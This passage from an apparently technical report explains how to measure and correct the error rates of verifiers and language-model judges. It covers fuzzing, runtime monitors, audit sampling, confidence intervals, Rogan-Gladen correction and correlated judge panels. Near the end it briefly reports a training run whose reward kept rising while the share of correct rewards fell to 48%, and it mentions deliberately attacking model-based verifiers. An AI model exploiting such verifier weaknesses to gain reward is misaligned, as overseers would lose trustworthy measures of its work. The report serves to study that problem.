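A proof can still help people choose which rules to test, because it shows which ones the conclusion depends on. In a further experiment, the team planted one wrong rule at a time and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules, a valid proof based on them and access to the game. In 17 of 63 runs, Claude found a move whose outcome the rules predicted wrongly. It succeeded in 32 runs when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used, and in 35 when the team told it which rule was wrong. Most of the improvement from the list was on the easier level, and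 on the harder one successes rose only from 1 to 3 out of 21 runs.

### Fuzzing at the edge of a proof

A fuzzer can reach code that no proof covers, such as the archive reader in lean-zip, and each failure it finds comes with an input that reproduces it. But a fuzzer needs a way to detect failures. Most look for crashes and memory errors, so they miss wrong results that cause neither.

A unit proof can give a better sign of failure because its assertions describe correct results. Priya and colleagues adapted 146 of Amazon's unit proofs for the fuzzer libFuzzer, so that each random run also checked the assertions. The fuzzer could also run functions containing assembly code, which KLEE, another verification tool in the study, could not handle.

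The proofs' assumptions make fuzzing difficult. Suppose a proof assumes that a buffer's capacity is at most 1,000. A random 64-bit number is that small only about once in 18 quadrillion tries, and the fuzzer would abandon all the other runs. The team therefore had the program bring oversized numbers into the permitted range before continuing. This makes fuzzing practical, but the fuzzer never tests what happens if a real caller asks for a larger buffer. To test the assumption itself, people have to supply inputs that violate it, as Fonseca and colleagues did when their fuzzer duplicated network packets.

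### Monitors for modelling assumptions

Fuzzing usually takes place before release, while a monitor checks assumptions as the system runs. Suppose a proof that a train stops before a red signal assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. If the train starts braking at 20 metres per second, its speed half a second later should be at most 19.5. A reading of 19.8 means the assumption is false at that moment or the sensor is faulty. If the brakes continue at that rate, the train needs 500 metres to stop instead of 200.

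ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives runtime monitors from the formal model. A theorem prover turns the model into a condition on successive measurements, which holds only if the model permits the observed change. If the condition fails, the system switches to a fallback action, such as emergency braking. This protects people only if the fallback is safe and the monitor detects the problem early enough for the fallback to work.

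Pan and colleagues use a similar idea for learned rules. After each batch of moves, their system tests every rule against all the recorded moves, and it cannot continue playing until it has revised or withdrawn every rule that a move contradicts. Over 25 games, it wrote 742 rules and withdrew 143.

The team also tested whether learned rules could detect a change in the game. In one game, a click changes 38 cells on the screen, but in two altered versions it changes 110 or 146. The rules flagged all 4,031 moves in the altered versions. These changes are large, so the result does not show how well a monitor would detect a subtle one.

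Monitors also raise false alarms when the model is too narrow. In another game, the system's first rules rejected about 30% of valid moves on new screens. Under these rules, bumping into a wall used energy only on the two levels where the system had seen this happen. After the system reorganised its rules, it rejected at most about 0.5% of valid moves.

A monitor can test an assumption only if the relevant event occurs. No recorded move revealed the missing rule about fuel until the system grew a block onto fuel. In the same game the winning move is free, but a player cannot observe this on an unwinnable level, and in some runs the system did not treat the move as free. A monitor also doesn't test whether the specification matches what people wanted. If engineers programmed the train to stop at the wrong signal, it could do so without violating any assumption about its brakes.

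### Methods and causes of error

The table shows which causes of error each method can expose. The last column is for bugs in the checking program.

| Method | Wrong modelling assumption | Incomplete or mistaken specification | Distribution shift | Bug in the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation testing | Only if the labels come from the real system | Yes, for the kinds of change people try | Only if the altered candidates resemble the new inputs | Yes |
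| Vacuity check | Sometimes, if the assumption makes an assertion unreachable | Only if a condition can never fail | No | Rarely |
| Second checker | Yes, if the two checkers assume different things | Rarely, if both read the same specification | No | Yes, unless both have a bug that affects the same candidate |
| Fuzzing | Yes, if the inputs violate the assumption | Only if the failure is visible, such as a crash | Only if the inputs resemble the new ones | Yes, if people fuzz the checker itself |
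| Runtime monitor | Yes, if the system can observe the violation | No | Yes, if the shift violates a monitored assumption | No |

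## Measuring error rates

Mutation tests and fuzzers show that a verifier can err, but not how often it errs in ordinary use, because their test cases are designed to make it fail. To measure error rates, evaluators must take candidates from ordinary use, determine by other means which are good, and compare those findings with the verifier's verdicts.

### Sampling by verdict

When one verdict is rare, it is better to sample accepted and rejected candidates separately, then have people label both samples without seeing the verdicts. Labelling a single random sample of all candidates is the simplest method, but most of the effort goes to the common verdict. If a verifier accepts 5% of candidates, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten acceptances.

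The labels give two shares:

- x, the share of accepted candidates that are bad;
- y, the share of rejected candidates that are good.

Like the 38% in the TinyV study, these are shares of verdicts, not error rates. To convert them, one also needs A, the share of all candidates that the verifier accepts, which the verifier's log supplies without any labelling. Every candidate then belongs to one of four groups:

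| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A(1 − x) | (1 − A)y |
| Bad | Ax | (1 − A)(1 − x′), with x′ = y |

The error rates follow by dividing within each row:

false-negative rate = (1 − A)y / [A(1 − x) + (1 − A)y]

false-positive rate = Ax / [Ax + (1 − A)(1 − y)]

Candidates without a verdict form a third group, which needs its own sample. The same weighting works for types of input. If auditors label extra set-valued answers because these are rare, they have to weight the results by the actual frequency of such answers.

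Small samples also need a suitable confidence interval. The textbook 95% interval for a share p measured on n labels, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when errors are rare. For 2 errors in 101 labels it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and for no errors it has no width at all. Xin instead used the Wilson interval, which cannot go below zero:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

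For 2 errors in 101, this gives an interval of 0.5% to 6.9%. If auditors find no errors, the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 labels. They would need about 380 labels without an error to lower it to 1%.

### An audit of counterexample checkers

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit that sampled by verdict. The team removed one hypothesis from each of a set of undergraduate theorems, which usually makes the theorem false. For example, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. Without the word "closed" this is false, and f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. A language model must write a counterexample as a line of Python. A separate program for each conjecture then checks that the remaining hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Gemini 3.1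 Pro wrote these programs, and the team used them to test and train models.

One of the researchers judged 101 outputs that the programs had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and confirmed 99 of the acceptances and 74 of the rejections. So x is 2/101 (2.0%) and y is 2/76 (2.6%). Zouak and colleagues call the 2.0% a "false-accept rate", but it is one minus precision, and the false-positive rate could be much higher or lower.

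Suppose the programs accept 100 of 1,000 outputs, of which about 98 are good and 2 are bad. Of the 900 rejected outputs, about 23.7 are good and 876.3 are bad. The false-negative rate is 23.7 out of 121.7, or about 19%, and the false-positive rate is 2 out of 878, or about 0.2%. The table repeats the calculation for two other acceptance rates. The ranges come from substituting the Wilson limits for y into the first formula and those for x into the second, each time holding the other variable at its measured value.

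| Share accepted | False-negative rate | Range | False-positive rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 6% to 46% | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.8% |
| 45% | 3% | 0.9% to 10% | 2% | 0.5% to 5.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 0.5% to 6% | 3% | 0.8% to 10% |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth, because the trained models in the audit solved between a third and a half of the test problems on the first attempt. The audit's reported accuracy of 97.7% (173 of 177) would be nearly the same in every row, so it does not reflect this variation.

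The widest range, 6% to 46%, results from having only two mistaken rejections. When a verifier accepts few candidates, mistaken rejections can be a small share of all rejections but a large share of the good candidates, so most of the labelling effort should go to rejections. With 760 labelled rejections and the same share of mistakes, the range would narrow to 14% to 27%.

The four disputed decisions also show how much the measured error rate depends on which outputs count as good. One rejected output was correct, but the prompt had described the expected format as `Matrix` when the checking program needed `sympy.Matrix`. In the other mistaken rejection, the conjecture was still true without the missing hypothesis. The model correctly answered that there was no counterexample, but the program could only accept a counterexample. Zouak and colleagues conclude that none of the four cases was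 due to an incorrect checking program. This is reasonable for the two rejections but harder to reconcile with one of the acceptances, in which the program accepted an object that did not violate the conjecture's conclusion.

The annotator also noted several rejected outputs in which the mathematics was right and only the Python was wrong, and counted these as correct rejections. If the aim is a valid counterexample rather than working code, they are false negatives. Only nine of the rejections have written notes, so the number of such cases is unknown. If there were three, y would rise from 2/76 to 5/76, and the false-negative rate in the middle row would rise from 3% to about 8%.

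### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Once people know a verifier's error rates, they can correct the scores it produces. Let θ be the true share of good candidates. The accepted share, which was the denominator in the formula for precision, can be rewritten:

accepted share = θ(1 − FNR) + (1 − θ)FPR = FPR + θ(1 − FPR − FNR)

The last bracket is Youden's J, so

θ = (accepted share − FPR) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a verifier with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10% accepts 60% of a model's answers, the model's corrected accuracy is (0.60 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 65%.

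*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for language-model judges and points out that the uncorrected score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. The two errors cancel out when the true accuracy θ equals FPR/(FPR + FNR), which is one third in the example above. A judge with a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10% overstates every accuracy below 75%. It also makes real improvements look smaller, because the accepted share rises by only J points for each point of true accuracy.

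The correction introduces uncertainty of its own, because people have to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the share of candidates the judge accepted, n is the number it scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good candidates with human labels. Suppose n is very large and people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad candidates. In the first example, the result is 65%, give or take about 5 points. If both error rates were 40% and the judge accepted half the answers, J would be 0.2 and the result would be 50%, give or take 34 points. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each labelled group, so that a group with no errors doesn't make the judge's error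 rate look certain.

The formula also shows where further labels help most. In the first example, uncertainty about the false-negative rate contributes far more than uncertainty about the false-positive rate, so it is better to label more good candidates than bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each in a pilot before deciding on the split.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to compare 65,704 pairs of comments and estimate how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper raise similar points. On labelled pairs, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J is 0.84. Comments on one paper are not independent, so the study computed its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers as well as the error rates. Three errors among 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-positive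 rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. If the classifier had called 4% of some group of pairs similar, that uncertainty alone would make the corrected share almost meaningless.

In an extreme case, the corrected share can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether titles recommended by language models were in a given catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers estimated the false-positive rate from only three labelled titles outside the catalogue. Three of the four corrected shares were negative, so the researchers kept the raw figures as their main result.

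### Error rates that do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new candidates as on the labelled ones. If the false-positive rate in the first example has drifted from 5% to 20%, the true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.20)/0.70, or about 57%, but the old rate would still give 65%. The drift can't be detected from the accepted share, which is 60% in both cases.

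Lee and colleagues say that their method remains unbiased under distribution shift. This is true if only the share of good candidates changes, but not if the verifier's error rates change, as they did for the judge that accepted 32% of one model's wrong solutions and 83% of another's.

Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to mismatched error rates. Suppose two models are both right half the time, and a judge wrongly rejects 30% of good answers from either. It wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers from the first model and 40% from the second, whose mistakes are harder to see. The judge therefore accepts 50% of the first model's answers and 55% of the second's. If people measure the error rates on the first model and use them for both, J is 0.4 and the corrected scores are 50% and 62.5%. The correction divides the second model's false 5-point lead by J, which increases it to 12.5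 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this effect in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
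| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model. Correcting them with shared error rates favoured it even more strongly and gave a misleadingly narrow interval. Using separate error rates avoided this false precision, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

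Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's average score without estimating its error rates. In its basic form, people label a random sample of the outputs being scored, and the difference between their average and the judge's on that sample is added to the judge's average on all the outputs. If the judge accepts 60% of all answers, and accepts 61% of a labelled sample in which 65% are good, the corrected score is 60 + 4 = 64%. PPI++, a version of this method, also gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative, which brings the result close to the average of the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the basic form has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate in large samples.

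Prediction-powered inference needs a new set of labels for every model. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if the labelled sample differs from the outputs being scored, and Fiedler agrees that the labels must come from the model under test. Rogan-Gladen is therefore useful when there are good reasons to think the error rates are stable, while prediction-powered inference is safer when people can label some of the current outputs.

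Fiedler recommends first checking whether J is reasonably large for each model and whether it differs between them. These checks gave clear warning in biology but can miss smaller problems. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models' values of J could have been chance. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

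Statistical correction also cannot make up for a weak judge. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, who showed that a Rogan-Gladen estimate can be further from the truth on average than the raw score. A theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) implies that if a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

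### Mistakes in the reference labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say so, and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. But Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on steps of mathematical reasoning.

Even careful labelling can distort the measured error rate of an accurate verifier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rejected candidates are good, and an annotator mislabels 2% of candidates at random. The annotator will label about 30 candidates good, nearly all of the 10 good ones and about 20 of the 990 bad ones, so the measured share of mistaken rejections will be about 3% instead of 1%. Having a second annotator check the apparent errors would remove most of the excess. But rechecking only the cases where the annotator and the verifier disagree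 misses those where both are wrong, so some of the agreements need a second label too.

Random labelling mistakes usually make a good verifier look worse than it is, but mistakes that the labeller shares with the verifier make it look better. In the recommender study, people labelled titles on a form that displayed the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls labels towards that verdict. A verifier also looks better than it is if auditors use one language model to label the verdicts of another and both accept the same wrong argument.

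### Nine judges with about two votes

A common remedy is to have several models from different companies vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the right answer.

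For each pair of judges, he calculated how strongly their errors correlated across 1,000 items. The average correlation, r, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Nine judges count as nine votes if the correlation between them, r, is 0, and as one vote if r is 1. At the measured correlation, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel. The first five judges already provided 1.96.

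The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts therefore can't replace true labels for measuring a verifier that errs 2% of the time.

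Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from two companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's to 1.94. Kohli estimates that panels of people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on his three sets of sentence-reading tasks, but he simulated those panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers.

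Part of the correlation could come from the reference labels. Kohli included many items on which people disagreed, and if the human majority is wrong or arbitrary, all competent judges are marked wrong together. This probably isn't the main cause, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired responses whose preferred answers don't depend on a vote among the 100 annotators. All these tasks involve choosing between a few fixed options, so the number of effective votes may be different for judges of long proofs or code.

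### Estimating error rates without labels

Latent-class methods try to estimate error rates without reference labels. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats each item's true label as unknown. It starts by guessing the labels, for example by majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates from those guesses. It then uses these rates to weight the votes, revises the guesses and repeats until the estimates settle. The method assumes that, given the true label, judges make mistakes independently of one another.

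This assumption is false if, for example, two of three judges are copies of the same model. Suppose the copies give the wrong yes-or-no verdict on 20% of items, while the third judge is independent and wrong on 5%. The copies always agree, so they win every vote. Starting from the majority verdicts, the method estimates an error rate of 0% for the copies and 23% for the third judge, which is how often it disagrees with them. The most accurate judge therefore appears to be the least accurate, and further rounds do not change the estimates.

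Kohli tried the method on his panel. On the main set of sentence pairs, it was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another set, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy also helped little. In the best stable case, the methods closed about 11% of the gap between the actual panel and one with independent errors.

Some newer methods model the shared causes of error directly. Kohli cites one called CARE, which reduced errors in combined verdicts by up to 25% in its developers' tests. But one cannot tell from the votes alone whether nine judges agree because they are right or because they share a misconception. So at least some labels have to come from a source that does not share the judges' mistakes, such as a calculation, an experiment or an expert in the subject.

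### What to report

Other people can use a published error rate only if they know what it refers to. The table lists the minimum information to report, given the problems above, and compares it with the protocol that Gupta and Joshi propose for studies of RLVR.

| What to report | What Gupta and Joshi ask for |
|---|---|
| The verifier's name, version, settings and supporting software | Name, version and extraction settings, with the grader used for the final evaluation listed separately |
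| The verdict rate | Coverage and the rate of invalid responses |
| Both error rates for each type of input, with intervals and numbers of labels | Both error rates, or J with an interval, and whether the errors are random or systematic |
| How people chose the sample and labelled it, and whether they saw the verdicts | Audited reference labels, and release of the verdicts |
| Repeated measurements on current outputs | Measurements on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training |

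The largest difference is that Gupta and Joshi accept J as an alternative to the two error rates, although J hides the split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. They note that some researchers advise developers to aim for high precision and others for high J. Readers can calculate precision or J if they have both error rates and the accepted share. The sampling method also needs to be public, because without it readers cannot tell whether "2% false accepts" is a share of acceptances or of bad candidates.

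Xin's audit is a good model for reporting error rates by input type. Xin wrote "n/a" instead of 0% where a checker had crashed on every input of a type, and included the types with no errors. None of the checkers rejected any of the 573 answers whose digits had been regrouped, and the interval of 0% to 0.7% shows how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Xin also pinned the version of a supporting parser library, because the checkers behave differently with other versions.

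Besides covering the verifier's error rates in their protocol, Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to deliberately attack model-based verifiers, report a trusted measure of success beside the training reward, and repeat experiments with different random seeds.

Training can make a rare error common, so measuring only at the start and end may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Developers who measured only at the start and end would learn that the verifier had failed but not when, so they would not know which saved version of the model to keep. They could find out roughly when it failed by labelling a small new sample of acceptances and rejections at each saved version.
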